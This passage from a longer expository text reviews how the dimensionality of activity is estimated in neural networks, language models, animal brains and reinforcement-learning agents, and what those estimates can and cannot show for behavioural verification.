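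A high true dimension causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is typically about 0.014 away from it in two dimensions, but about 0.84 away in 50 dimensions, which is most of the distance to the edge. A neighbourhood therefore spans most of the dataset. Balls around most points extend beyond the edge of the data, so the count of points inside them grows more slowly than $r^d$, which lowers the estimate. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran this test with 5,000 points and found that the shortfall grew drastically with the true dimension but hardly depended on the number of ambient dimensions.

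Authors therefore often describe their estimates as lower bounds. Behavioural verification needs an upper bound, because inferring a short behavioural summary from few dimensions requires that the policy use *at most* $k$ degrees of freedom. An estimate may not even be a lower bound on the number of meaningful variables, since noise can push it above that number. An estimate of 15 could come from two meaningful variables plus noise, or from a 40-dimensional cloud with too few points.

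### The rise and fall across layers

Despite these errors, the estimates form a regular pattern in trained networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied TwoNN to image classifiers layer by layer. The estimates were orders of magnitude below the number of units, and they rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output. Networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images better. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels did not show this pattern, so it is related to successful learning.

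Transformers have a similar profile. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) describe how Valeriani and colleagues reported a peak in the central layers in 2023, and how Cheng and colleagues influentially interpreted it in 2025 as a high-dimensional "abstraction phase". In their account, a language model combines abstract linguistic information during this phase, before later layers refine it into a prediction.

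*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already questioned the rise near the input, attributing it to estimating dimension from a limited set of points. Multiplying one coordinate of a surface by a large factor makes that coordinate dominate every distance, so the measured dimension drops to one even though the surface is still two-dimensional. A layer that undid this stretching would appear to add dimensions.

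### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer formalise this doubt in a theorem about Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than a fixed constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. Linear layers, ReLU, pooling, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz steps. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, so for transformers the theorem applies within a bounded region. The theorem does not cover abrupt operations, such as keeping only the $k$ largest values.

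TwoNN, Gride and Levina and Bickel's estimator all aim at the pointwise dimension,

$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \dfrac{\ln P(x, r)}{\ln r}$,

where $P(x, r)$ is the probability that a random input produces activity within a distance $r$ of $x$. This is the exponent in the counting rule, taken to the limit of very small neighbourhoods.

Suppose a layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ maps $x$ to $y$. Every point within $r/L$ of $x$ ends up within $r$ of $y$, so the probability within $r$ of $y$ is at least the probability within $r/L$ of $x$. If the probability within $r$ of $x$ shrinks as $r^d$, the probability within $r$ of $y$ is at least a constant times $(r/L)^d$. It can't shrink faster than $r^d$, so the dimension at $y$ is at most $d$. Stretching can't raise this bound, because $L$ only changes the constant factor, which doesn't matter in the limit of small $r$. A layer can bend a curve so that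 it spans thousands of linear dimensions, but the curve's intrinsic dimension stays at most one.

The true dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise. When the estimate rises between two layers, the theorem rules out the bias being about the same in both. Researchers had hoped it would be, because comparisons between layers would then be sound even if every estimate was too low. Estimating the dimension separately for each image category doesn't solve the problem. Schulte and Rügamer did this for ResNet-34, an image classifier, and the estimates still rose.

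They conclude that the estimated patterns do not indicate the true dimension at all, which is a little stronger than what they prove. The theorem shows that the bias changes between layers, but not which layer has the larger error. The early estimates may be much too low. If so, and if the peak is a valid lower bound, the theorem implies that the same bound holds for every earlier layer, including the input.

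For language models, the exact intrinsic dimension is zero at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its infinitely many possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each prompt produces one point of activity at each position and layer. Around any point with probability $c$, the probability within distance $r$ never falls below $c$, however small $r$ becomes, and $\ln c/\ln r$ goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images, because they regard the finite precision of an image file as a technical approximation to continuous light, whereas there is nothing halfway between two words.

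A dimension of zero does not mean that the model's behaviour can be summarised briefly. A set of separate points can be infinite and spread across thousands of linear directions, and the model's behaviour at one point need not resemble its behaviour at the next. Any useful dimension for a language model therefore describes the cloud of points at some finite scale.

### What the estimates describe

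To find out what drives the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 passages from Wikipedia through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and recorded the activity at the last token. Distances between points grew from layer to layer, and in the early layers near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios towards 1. Suppose two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, a ratio of 1.10. If both move 10 further away, the ratio falls to 1.05, and the shortcut $\ln 2/\ln\mu$ goes from about 7 to about 14. (Doubling both distances would have left the ratio unchanged.)

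The estimates followed nearly the same curve as the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Both rose steeply in early layers and fell in later ones, and the match also held for several image networks. Layer width can't explain the rise because it was 4,096 throughout, and the average angle between activity vectors barely changed. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret the estimates as reflecting how widely the variance is spread across linear directions.

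The evidence for this reading is that the curves look alike, and two older results count against treating the quantities as the same. In Levina and Bickel's cigar, the effective rank drops from 5 to about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9, while the neighbour estimate does not change. Ansuini and colleagues also reported that linear methods such as PCA could not reproduce their results. Sample size may explain the discrepancy. When points are dense, as in the cigar, the nearest neighbours reveal local structure. With 10,000 points in thousands of dimensions, even the nearest neighbour may be so far away that the ratio mostly reflects the overall shape of the cloud. The estimates would then be closer to the quantities in the previous section than their name suggests.

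Which points count as near also depends on the texts the experimenter collects. Osman and colleagues gathered sets of 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from one to 10,000. Activity for the same noun in different contexts tends to cluster. With 25 nouns, each noun has 400 passages, so a neighbourhood of 128 points can fit inside one noun's cluster, and Gride measures how context changes the activity for that noun. With 2,500 nouns, each noun has four passages, so the same neighbourhood size takes in many nouns, and Gride measures how they lie relative to one another. The switch from measuring context to measuring relations between nouns begins when the neighbourhood size equals the number of passages per noun. This held in all eight models they tested.

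The choice can reverse a conclusion. In natural text, nouns had a much higher estimate than prepositions in Qwen3-8B. But the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, or roughly four passages per noun and 230 per preposition, so the comparison was between the spread across different nouns and the spread within each preposition. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

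The peak in the central layers appeared at both scales, so this switch didn't produce it, though it did produce a second, sharper peak near the output. Neighbour-based estimates can thus reveal a reproducible change in how a network arranges its activity if the comparison fixes the inputs, the sample size and the neighbourhood size. They can't support the claim that a policy has fourteen degrees of freedom at layer 10.

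### A local participation ratio

Noise is less of a problem if the experimenter can record everything twice. Chun and colleagues extend their corrected participation ratio to small neighbourhoods. They compute the ratio for the points within a radius $r$ of each point, then average the results. A small enough patch of a curved surface is nearly flat, so its variance lies along $d$ directions, and the ratio approaches $d$ if the variance is spread fairly evenly across them. Their two-recording noise correction works here without changes. TwoNN has no comparable correction, because noise alters the distances it uses.

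They tested this on artificial neurons whose activity was a sine function of a few hidden variables, with added noise about 0.3 times as large as the signal. As the radius shrank, the corrected local ratio approached the true number of variables, whereas TwoNN gave a much higher figure. The uncorrected local ratio was too low because small neighbourhoods contain few points, which makes the sampling bias most severe. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, the corrected ratio was again far below TwoNN's estimate. The true value there is unknown, but noise would produce a gap in the same direction.

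The method corrects the overestimate caused by noise, but it needs at least four points in each neighbourhood. In high dimensions, a patch small enough to be flat may contain fewer than four, so the method does not solve the shortage of close neighbours. This makes it less useful for language models, where noise is a minor problem.

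## Dimensionality measured in brains

About ten linear dimensions or fewer describe most of the activity recorded from a monkey's motor cortex as it reaches for a target. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) reports participation ratios of 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in another. Activity in other brain areas is also low-dimensional. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) compares 20 experiments on smell, vision, memory and movement. Every experiment found far fewer dimensions than neurons, such as 12 dimensions for 993 neurons.

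These counts are very low compared with the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex. The circuit may be unable to produce more varied activity, or reaching for one of eight targets may not require it.

### A limit set by the task

Gao and colleagues' theory makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. If a reach lasts a time $T$ and the population's activity takes a time $\tau$ to change appreciably, the point representing the activity can turn in a new direction only about $T/\tau$ times during the reach. The exact limit on the participation ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;T/\tau$. For the first monkey, $T$ was 600 milliseconds and $\tau$ was 126 milliseconds, so the participation ratio for a single reach could be at most 3.8.

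Reaching in every direction adds a second variable, the angle. Activity changes gradually with angle too, over a distance $\Delta$ that is roughly the range of directions to which a typical neuron responds. A full circle is $2\pi$, so at any one moment the limit across all angles is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;2\pi/\Delta$. With a $\Delta$ of 1.82 radians, this is about 2.8. The activity has the most room if time and angle change it independently, in which case the two limits multiply:

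$NTC = \sqrt{\dfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\dfrac{T}{\tau} \times \sqrt{\dfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\dfrac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \dfrac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$.

NTC stands for neural task complexity. With more task variables, one multiplies the range of each and divides by the distance over which activity changes along it, with a constant in front. Gao and colleagues prove that the participation ratio $D$ of activity averaged over trials satisfies

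$D \le \min(M, NTC)$,

where $M$ is the number of recorded neurons. If $D$ is close to $M$ and far below NTC, recording more neurons may raise it. If it is close to NTC and far below $M$, only a richer task or faster-changing activity can. A value far below both would mean that the circuit restricts activity in some further way.

The limits for the two monkeys were 10.5 and 8.6, not far above the measured dimensionalities of 7.1 and 4.6. If the unrecorded neurons are like the recorded ones, the dimensionality of a recording of the whole motor cortex would stay within these limits.

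After the experiment, Gao and colleagues could only make the task simpler, which they did by analysing parts of the data. They took stretches of 100 to 600 milliseconds from reaches in one direction, and separately took all directions at one moment. In both cases the participation ratio stayed close to the predicted limit as that limit changed. Discarding two thirds of the first monkey's neurons, or half of the second's, made little difference. They also describe a network whose dimension is far below its limit because it amplifies only a few directions of activity, so the result isn't true by definition.

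They conclude that motor cortex activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allow. This slightly overstates the result for the complete data, where the ratios were 68% and 53% of the limits. Smoothness is also partly a property of the brain. The experimenter sets $T$ and the range of angles, but $\tau$ and $\Delta$ come from the recordings, and a circuit that could change its activity faster would have a higher limit. Still, a ratio of 7 in an eight-target task is not evidence that motor cortex can use only seven degrees of freedom. A behavioural summary built around those seven would rely heavily on the fourth claim of the inference, that the situations tested represent those that matter.

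### Mixed responses and simple readouts

A memory experiment found that activity in prefrontal cortex varied along every dimension the task allowed. Neurons that respond to combinations of task features help explain this.

Suppose a situation has two features, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. One neuron's activity equals $a$, another's equals $b$, and a third's equals $a + b$. The third neuron mixes the features but adds no dimension, because its activity is a weighted sum of the other two. The activity patterns for the four possible situations therefore lie on a plane, and a downstream neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can't respond only when exactly one feature is present. If a fourth neuron fires only when both features are present, its activity is $ab$ and the four patterns no longer lie on a plane. The downstream neuron can then compute $a + b - 2ab$, which equals 1 when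 exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Nonlinear mixing of this kind raises the dimension, and with it the number of different outputs that a simple readout can produce.

In the experiment, two monkeys memorised two objects in order. The first came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, and the test was either recognition or recall, which makes $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ conditions. The recordings covered 237 neurons, many of which responded nonlinearly to combinations of task variables. Noise makes it hard to count dimensions directly, so the experimenters counted how many yes/no labellings of the 24 conditions a linear readout could learn. This number grows roughly as $2^d$, where $d$ is the dimension.

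While the monkeys held both objects in memory, the estimate approached its maximum, $d = 24$. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single aspect of the task gave an estimate below 8. The estimate for the real neurons depends partly on an assumption, because the experimenters enlarged the population by reusing recorded responses with the objects' identities swapped. The dimension was lower when the monkeys made recall errors, and neither the number of trials nor a change in average firing rate explained the drop. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the extra dimensions are useful.

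This result is more compatible with the reaching data than it seems, although people often cite it as evidence that brain activity is high-dimensional and the reaching data as evidence that it is low-dimensional. In Gao and colleagues' theory, the task complexity of $P$ separate conditions is $P$, so an experiment with 24 conditions can't reveal more than 24 dimensions. Each experiment has its own limit, which the measured dimensionality reached in prefrontal cortex and came fairly close to in motor cortex. The experiments also used different measures of dimensionality. A direction with little variance adds almost nothing to the participation ratio, but it counts fully towards the number of possible classifications if a readout can detect it above the noise.

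### Recording a million neurons

So far the number of neurons has hardly mattered, because the task limited the dimensionality. A freely behaving animal doesn't repeat a task hundreds of times, so researchers can't average its neural activity over repeats. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew linearly with the number of neurons recorded together, and grew faster between trials than while the rats responded to a stimulus.

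Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing as they recorded more neurons. Half of the variance lay within 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. The rest lay in an ever-increasing number of dimensions with no immediate connection to behaviour. The activity patterns behind these dimensions were fine-grained and spread over the whole cortex.

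The mice could run on a treadmill or groom while several cameras filmed them. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, over 90% of the dimensions that stood out from noise were unrelated to spontaneous movement or sensory input. These thousands of dimensions changed over periods ranging from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, doesn't know what they do, but suggests they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

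If that guess is right, it counts against the third claim of the inference, that behaviour reveals the internal state. A hungry mouse and a sated one might groom the same way but act differently when food appears. But the guess may be wrong, and a dimension with no visible correlate during an hour of grooming might never affect behaviour.

### Recordings that level off

In the zebrafish recordings of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the participation ratio levels off as more spots are sampled. They imaged about 2,000 small spots per fish, each probably covering several neurons, while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. They enlarged the sample by adding spots at random from across the brain.

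Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, report the same in mouse cortex and give a formula for the whole curve. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average variance of a neuron. Three numbers, each a fraction of $\bar{a}$, describe the covariance matrix: $v$ is the standard deviation of the variances, $m$ is the average covariance between two neurons, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those covariances. The sum of the variances is $N\bar{a}$. The $N$ squared variances add up to $N\bar{a}^2(1 + v^2)$, and the $N(N-1)$ squared covariances to $N(N-1)\bar{a}^2(m^2 + s^2)$. Put into the covariance form of the participation ratio, these sums give

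$PR = \dfrac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2 + s^2)}$.

When $N$ is small, the last term hardly matters and the ratio grows in proportion to the number of neurons, much as Mazzucato and colleagues saw in rats. When $N$ is large, the last term dominates and the ratio approaches $1/(m^2 + s^2)$, which is Wang and colleagues' limit in other symbols. Here is an invented example with $v = 1$ and $m = 0.01$, for two values of $s$:

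| Neurons | Ratio if $s = 0.05$ | Ratio if $s = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 50 |
| 275 | 101 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 218 | 455 |
| 10,000 | 357 | 2,500 |
| Ceiling | 385 | 5,000 |

The two populations have nearly the same dimensionality with 100 neurons, but differ by a factor of seven with 10,000. Their average covariance is the same, and the gap comes entirely from how much the covariances vary from pair to pair. A population's dimensionality can therefore have a low ceiling even if its correlations average close to zero.

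Dahmen and colleagues measured these numbers in the visual cortex of mice shown only a grey screen. Each of the 26 sessions had between 125 and 520 neurons. The activity moved abruptly between distinct states, usually about seven per session, and the researchers analysed each state separately. Within states, $s$ was more than nine times $m$. They used the measured values in the formula to predict that the ratio would level off by a few thousand neurons.

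That is an extrapolation from a few hundred neurons, and it assumes that $v$, $m$ and $s$ stay the same in a larger population. Calcium imaging of up to 10,000 neurons in another part of the mouse cortex provided a test. Predictions from 275 of those neurons were, on average, within one standard deviation of the value measured with far more. This is decent support, although the standard deviation was typically 28% of the true value.

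Their explanation is strong feedback within the network. A signal can travel from one neuron to another along many indirect paths, and when feedback is strong, even long paths have an effect. The set of paths differs from pair to pair, so the covariances differ as well and $s$ is large. If $R$ measures the strength of feedback, with the network becoming unstable at $R = 1$, the theory gives

$\dfrac{PR}{N} = (1 - R^2)^2$.

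At $R = 0.9$, 10,000 neurons would have a ratio of about 360, and at $R = 0.8$ about 1,300. The estimated $R$ was above 0.8 in 93% of the states. In this range, a small change in feedback has a large effect on dimension. Two states in the same session differed in dimension by about half or more, so no single number describes the dimension of a mouse's visual cortex.

A ratio of several hundred counts as low-dimensional compared with 10,000 neurons, but Dahmen and colleagues point out that it isn't small in absolute terms. No short behavioural summary would cover several hundred independent quantities.

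### How both results can be right

The results come from different measures. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which splits the neurons into two groups and looks for patterns that reliably occur in both. They counted every reliable pattern, however little variance it explained. According to Wang and colleagues, Manley and colleagues had already observed that estimates based on PCA often level off. So the two sides mostly agree about what results each method will give.

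A spectrum from human vision shows how much the two kinds of count can differ. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of people who viewed about 10,000 photographs, each more than once. To exclude noise, they found directions using one set of photographs, then checked whether responses to held-out photographs along those directions agreed between viewings. The variance along each direction fell with its rank $k$, following a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude. For one person it was roughly proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, and the others' spectra were very similar.

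Suppose the eigenvalues of a population follow $k^{-1.6}$ exactly. The participation ratio is about 4.1 if an experimenter can detect 100 directions, and about 4.5 with 10,000 or infinitely many. A study that counts detectable directions could therefore report unbounded growth in dimensionality, while one that uses the participation ratio could report a plateau, and both would be correct about the same population.

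The exponent of 1.6 depends on the statistical method, so 4.5 isn't an estimate of the human brain's effective dimensionality. Gauthaman and colleagues argue that a single dimensionality is ill-defined for such a spectrum, because any estimate depends on the number of images and the recording resolution. They also had to pool directions of similar rank, since most were too faint to detect individually. After aligning the activity of different people, they found many of the same directions in all of them, so the faint directions are unlikely to be just noise.

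Wang and colleagues' own spectra suggest the same sort of growth. When they divided each eigenvalue's rank by the number of neurons, the curves for small and large random samples nearly coincided over a wide range. Where the curves coincide, doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of directions above any fixed level of variance. The participation ratio levels off in the same fish because a few very large eigenvalues dominate it. Wang and colleagues take the plateau to mean that the brain encodes experience in a finite set of dimensions, but a participation ratio cannot establish that.

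The ratio also depends on how the experimenter chooses neurons. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of enlarging a sample: adding neurons at random from the whole brain, widening an anatomical region, and adding neurons with similar activity. Neurons with similar activity have large covariances, which keep the ratio low. As the sample expands to less similar neurons, it includes new kinds of activity and the ratio keeps rising. If neighbouring neurons do similar things, imaging an ever-larger patch of cortex raises the ratio in the same way, and the growth may look unbounded.

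In zebrafish this effect was small. The correlation between a neuron's location and what it does averaged about 0.34, which lowers the ratio by at most about 11% in Wang and colleagues' formula. The effect could be larger in parts of the mammalian cortex where neurons form orderly maps.

A small sample of neurons is enough for some purposes. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons sufficed to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity in recordings from monkey visual cortex. Studying the 16 behaviour-related dimensions in a mouse's cortex may not require a million neurons either. But to claim that the cortex uses *at most* 16 dimensions, one would have to show that the remaining half of the variance makes no difference, which can't be inferred from a plateau in the participation ratio.

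### Flying bats and walking monkeys

If simple tasks keep the dimension low, harder tasks should raise it. Styr, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, recorded from the motor cortex of five fruit bats as they flew around a large room. A bat controls about twenty joint angles in each wing and beats its wings about eight times a second. The bats settled into a few routes and repeated them very precisely, so the researchers could average each wingbeat of a route over many flights.

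On one route, the first ten principal components of 203 bat neurons explained only about half the variance, and it took 75 to reach 90%. Across all routes, the number of components needed to reach 90% averaged 48.5% of the number of neurons. This percentage depends on how many neurons are recorded. If the number of components levels off as more neurons are added, as it does in mice, the same analysis with 2,000 neurons would give a much lower percentage.

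Noise might also account for some of the 75 dimensions. Styr and colleagues found that the count stayed high when they kept only the most consistent neurons, and that estimates that allowed for noise were still high. A separate analysis, which excluded variation unique to each neuron, found about 20 shared factors on average and 28 at most. This shared count is probably the safer estimate, and it is still large for motor cortex.

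The bats' neural activity hardly repeated from one wingbeat to the next. On average, 3.6% of the variance was common to all wingbeats, whereas in earlier reaching experiments between 49% and 77% was common to all the movements tested. About half the neurons stayed silent for at least half of the wingbeats, and different wingbeats involved different groups of neurons. Styr and colleagues think this is because fast flight leaves little room for error, so the motor cortex has to adjust every beat. They add that dimensionality can also expand in a very simple task if the task demands varied and continually precise control.

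Some of the increase may be due to the flights lasting longer than a reach. The route with 75 components had 25 groups of wingbeats, or about three seconds of flight. If activity in the bats changed no faster than in Gao and colleagues' first monkey, the limit on the participation ratio would be about 19 for a flight of that length, compared with 3.8 for one reach. The true limit is probably higher, since some bat neurons fired with millisecond precision.

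Walking monkeys provide the contrast. Borgognon, Macellari and colleagues (2025), in *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex*, recorded from two macaques as they walked along a corridor, across a ladder, up and down stairs, over obstacles and on a treadmill. Two to four components were enough for 90% of the variance in any one task. When they pooled all five tasks, the count depended on the area:

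| Area | Components for all five tasks | Variance in directions shared by all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex, involved in planning | 8.05 | 20% |
| Primary motor cortex | 5.33 | 56% |
| Somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position | 4.78 | 68% |

The pooled count would have been between 10 and 20 if each task had used its own directions, and between 2 and 4 if all the tasks had used the same ones. Primary motor cortex was closer to the second case, which is consistent with the finding in the title of *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*. Premotor cortex changed much more with the task, so a recording on the treadmill alone would have missed most of the directions it used in the other tasks.

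Borgognon and colleagues recognised that smoothing their recordings limited the dimensionality they could measure. They converted spikes to firing rates with a filter 128 milliseconds wide, and a step lasted 942 milliseconds, so they could have measured at most about $942/128$, or 7.4, dimensions in one task. The actual counts were well below this. Halving the filter width hardly changed them, but doubling it reduced them.

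Walking may have appeared lower-dimensional than flight because it makes fewer demands, but the two analyses also treated movement differently. Borgognon and colleagues averaged all the steps of a task into one typical step, whereas Styr and colleagues kept the successive wingbeats of a flight separate. If Styr and colleagues had averaged the wingbeats, they would have kept the 3.6% of variance common to all of them and lost nearly everything that made the activity high-dimensional. The low counts for walking therefore describe only the typical step. If a monkey misplaced a foot once and caught itself, the activity behind that correction would have almost disappeared in the average. Perich, who worked on the monkey study, now expects both linear and intrinsic dimension to be higher than the early experiments suggested, because those experiments mostly used constrained tasks.

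## Dimensionality of policies trained by reinforcement learning

Artificial policies avoid some of the difficulties of brain recordings. Researchers can record every unit without noise, put the policy in any situation, and retrain it from scratch with a different architecture. Many of the policies they study this way are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its network's weights to collect more reward.

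When people call a policy trained by reinforcement learning low-dimensional, they may be describing the states of the world that the agent visits, the features it uses to estimate future reward, or the activity of its hidden units. Only the last two are inside the policy. A network with complicated internals can still move a robot through a simple set of positions.

### States the agent visits

The state of a simulated robot is a list of $d_s$ numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and an action is a list of $d_a$ numbers, usually the torques at its joints. If the agent starts from a given state and holds one action, the state it reaches depends only on the $d_a$ numbers of the action and how long it holds them. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023) builds on this idea to argue that the states an agent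 can reach under any smooth policy form a surface of at most $d_a + 1$ dimensions.

That is hard to reconcile with a standard example from control theory, in which a cart moves on a straight track and a single action sets the rate at which its acceleration changes. A suitable sequence of actions can bring the cart to any combination of position, velocity and acceleration, so the reachable states fill three dimensions instead of two.

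The later theorem by Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, is narrower. It covers only the states that an agent attains within a short time $\delta$ of a given starting state, using policies that training actually produces. The state must change smoothly and without randomness, according to

$\dfrac{ds}{dt} = g(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{d_a} h_i(s)\,a_i$,

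where $g$ is the drift that occurs whatever the agent does and $h_i$ is the push from the $i$-th component of the action. The policy is a two-layer network whose width goes to infinity while its learning rate goes to zero. Only the first layer's weights change in training, they stay close enough to their starting values for the policy to be linear in them, and the training algorithm has access to the true gradients of the value function. Under these assumptions the attained states concentrate around a surface of dimension

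$m \le 2d_a + 1$,

apart from an error of order $\delta^3$. The number of state variables $d_s$ doesn't appear in the bound.

The bound of $2d_a + 1$ comes from expanding the agent's path in powers of time and keeping the first two. The actions push the state in $d_a$ directions, the way those pushes change as the state moves adds another $d_a$, and the drift adds one. For a simulated cheetah with six joint torques, the bound is 13. (In their outline of the proof, Tiwari and colleagues get $2d_a + 2$ when the elapsed time varies, one more than in the theorem.)

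The cart example shows why the time has to be short. If the agent holds an action of 1 for a time $t$, the acceleration changes by $t$, the velocity by $t^2/2$ and the position by $t^3/6$. After a tenth of a second these are 0.1, 0.005 and about 0.00017. The change in position is of order $t^3$, so it is part of the theorem's error term. Over a longer time, this change and the directions that the theorem leaves out are no longer negligible.

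Tiwari and colleagues tested longer versions of this system, with three to ten state variables and still only one action. They drew 1,000 policies at random from the family in the theorem and collected 500,000 states. TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the ratio of the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours, never gave more than 3, even though controls that vary freely with time could have reached every state. So the type of policy can restrict the visited states even where the physics does not. These estimates need some caution, because a state's nearest neighbours may be the states just before and after it on the same path, and the ratio would then reflect the sampling interval.

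They also trained agents on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and pooled states from the test runs of several agents per robot. All four TwoNN estimates were below $2d_a + 1$ and far below $d_s$. In their 2023 paper, the estimates for four such robots had been close to $d_a + 1$. This is a fairly weak test of the theorem. TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, so an estimate below the bound would not be surprising even if the bound were wrong. The states also came from whole runs, which the theorem doesn't cover. Finally, the theorem is about very wide networks. On the cheetah task, the simplified linear policy matched an ordinary network throughout training only at widths above about 33,000 units.

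These estimates describe the situations that agents create for themselves, given the robot's physics. A deterministic policy that starts from one state in a deterministic world traces a single curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one however complicated the policy is. Anything above one comes from pooling different starting states or different agents. The network still assigns an action to every other state, including the one a robot is in after someone shoves it, and the dimension of the visited states does not limit what that action is. Using these results for behavioural verification would require some assurance that the robot stays near the surface, which is part of the fourth claim of the inference (that the situations tested represent those that matter).

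### Features that the agent needs

If a few coordinates are enough to locate the visited states, an agent might also need only a few to choose its actions. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding a hidden layer of only $d_a + 1$ units to the policy network, with an extra training objective to preserve distances along the surface of visited states. The agents matched or outperformed ordinary ones on three of four robots. They did worse on Reacher, a simple arm, possibly because preserving distances takes more linear dimensions than the surface has intrinsic ones. A ring, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but needs two linear ones.

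Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, varied the width systematically. In their agents, an encoder turns each observation into a vector $z$ of $D$ features. They multiply it by a fixed matrix,

$h = B^\top z$,

where the $k$ columns of $B$ are perpendicular and of length one. Only the $k$ numbers in $h$ go on to the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate value, the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward. They draw $B$ at random and never train it. This costs the agent little, because the encoder can learn to put whatever matters into the chosen directions. Todorov and Sabatelli prove that under gradient descent the mapping to $h$ changes exactly as it would if one trained an ordinary layer of width $k$. The experiment therefore measures how narrow this layer can be before the agent learns less well.

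The answer depended on the task:

- **CartPole and Acrobot**, two small balancing and swinging tasks: performance recovered at $k = 2$, against an encoder width of 128. With $k = 1$ the agents did clearly worse or failed.
- **MinAtar**, a set of simplified video games: one to three dimensions were enough, against an encoder width of 256.
- **Five Atari games and four MuJoCo robots**: learning failed at the smallest widths and recovered at a modest width that differed from task to task, against encoder widths of 512 and 256. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents learned reliably with $k = 8$, and changing the encoder's width made little difference.
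- **Ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks** learned by one agent: with $k = 24$, the agent did slightly better than one without the projection.

In Acrobot with $k = 2$, the visited points formed a thin band along which the estimated value changed smoothly. With $k = 3$, the points still lay near a two-dimensional sheet, and the little variation in the third direction was not closely related to value.

Todorov and Sabatelli offer a theoretical explanation for these thresholds. If the best value estimate is a weighted sum of the encoder's features, then $k$ only needs to match the rank of the weight matrix. That rank can't exceed the number of outputs, and a network that estimates one value per state has a single output, so the theory would allow $k = 1$. Thresholds above 1 presumably reflect what the agent needs to choose its actions, or what training can find in practice, so they don't directly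 measure the rank.

This result does concern the policy, though not the one that an unrestricted agent would have learned. The projection is in place from the start of training, so the experiment shows that some policy with a narrow layer earns as much reward. An unrestricted agent with the same score may use many more directions, and may act differently in situations that hardly affect the score. (Compressing a whole family of policies into a few parameters is a separate matter, which concerns parameter dimension.)

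In an agent with the projection, the action depends on $z$ only through the $k$ numbers in $h$, so the second claim of the inference is true by construction at that layer. The variance of recorded activity can't support nearly as strong a conclusion. The agent's behaviour still need not be simple, because the encoder can map an unfamiliar observation to any point in the $k$-dimensional space, and the rest of the network can divide even a two-dimensional space into complicated regions with different actions.

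### Hidden activity in simulated fish

The measured dimensionality of hidden activity can be much higher in unrestricted agents. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, trained simulated fish that sense their surroundings through electric fields, search for food and bite one another. Each fish has a 512-unit recurrent network, which carries its hidden state from one time step to the next. When four fish foraged together, the participation ratio averaged 81.3.

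Singh and colleagues describe this as relatively low-dimensional, and it is only 16% of the number of units. However, capturing 90% of the variance took 304 principal components, more than half the number of units.

With the same weights, the participation ratio rose as the group grew from one fish to four. It stayed near the value for a lone fish when the researchers disabled the sensor that detects other fish's electric discharges. The network has 12 of these sensor readings for each of three possible companions, and the readings for absent companions are always zero. More companions therefore mean more inputs that vary, which may partly explain the rise. The ratio measures the policy's internals in a particular situation, and a test with one fish would have missed some of the directions that the same network uses in a group.

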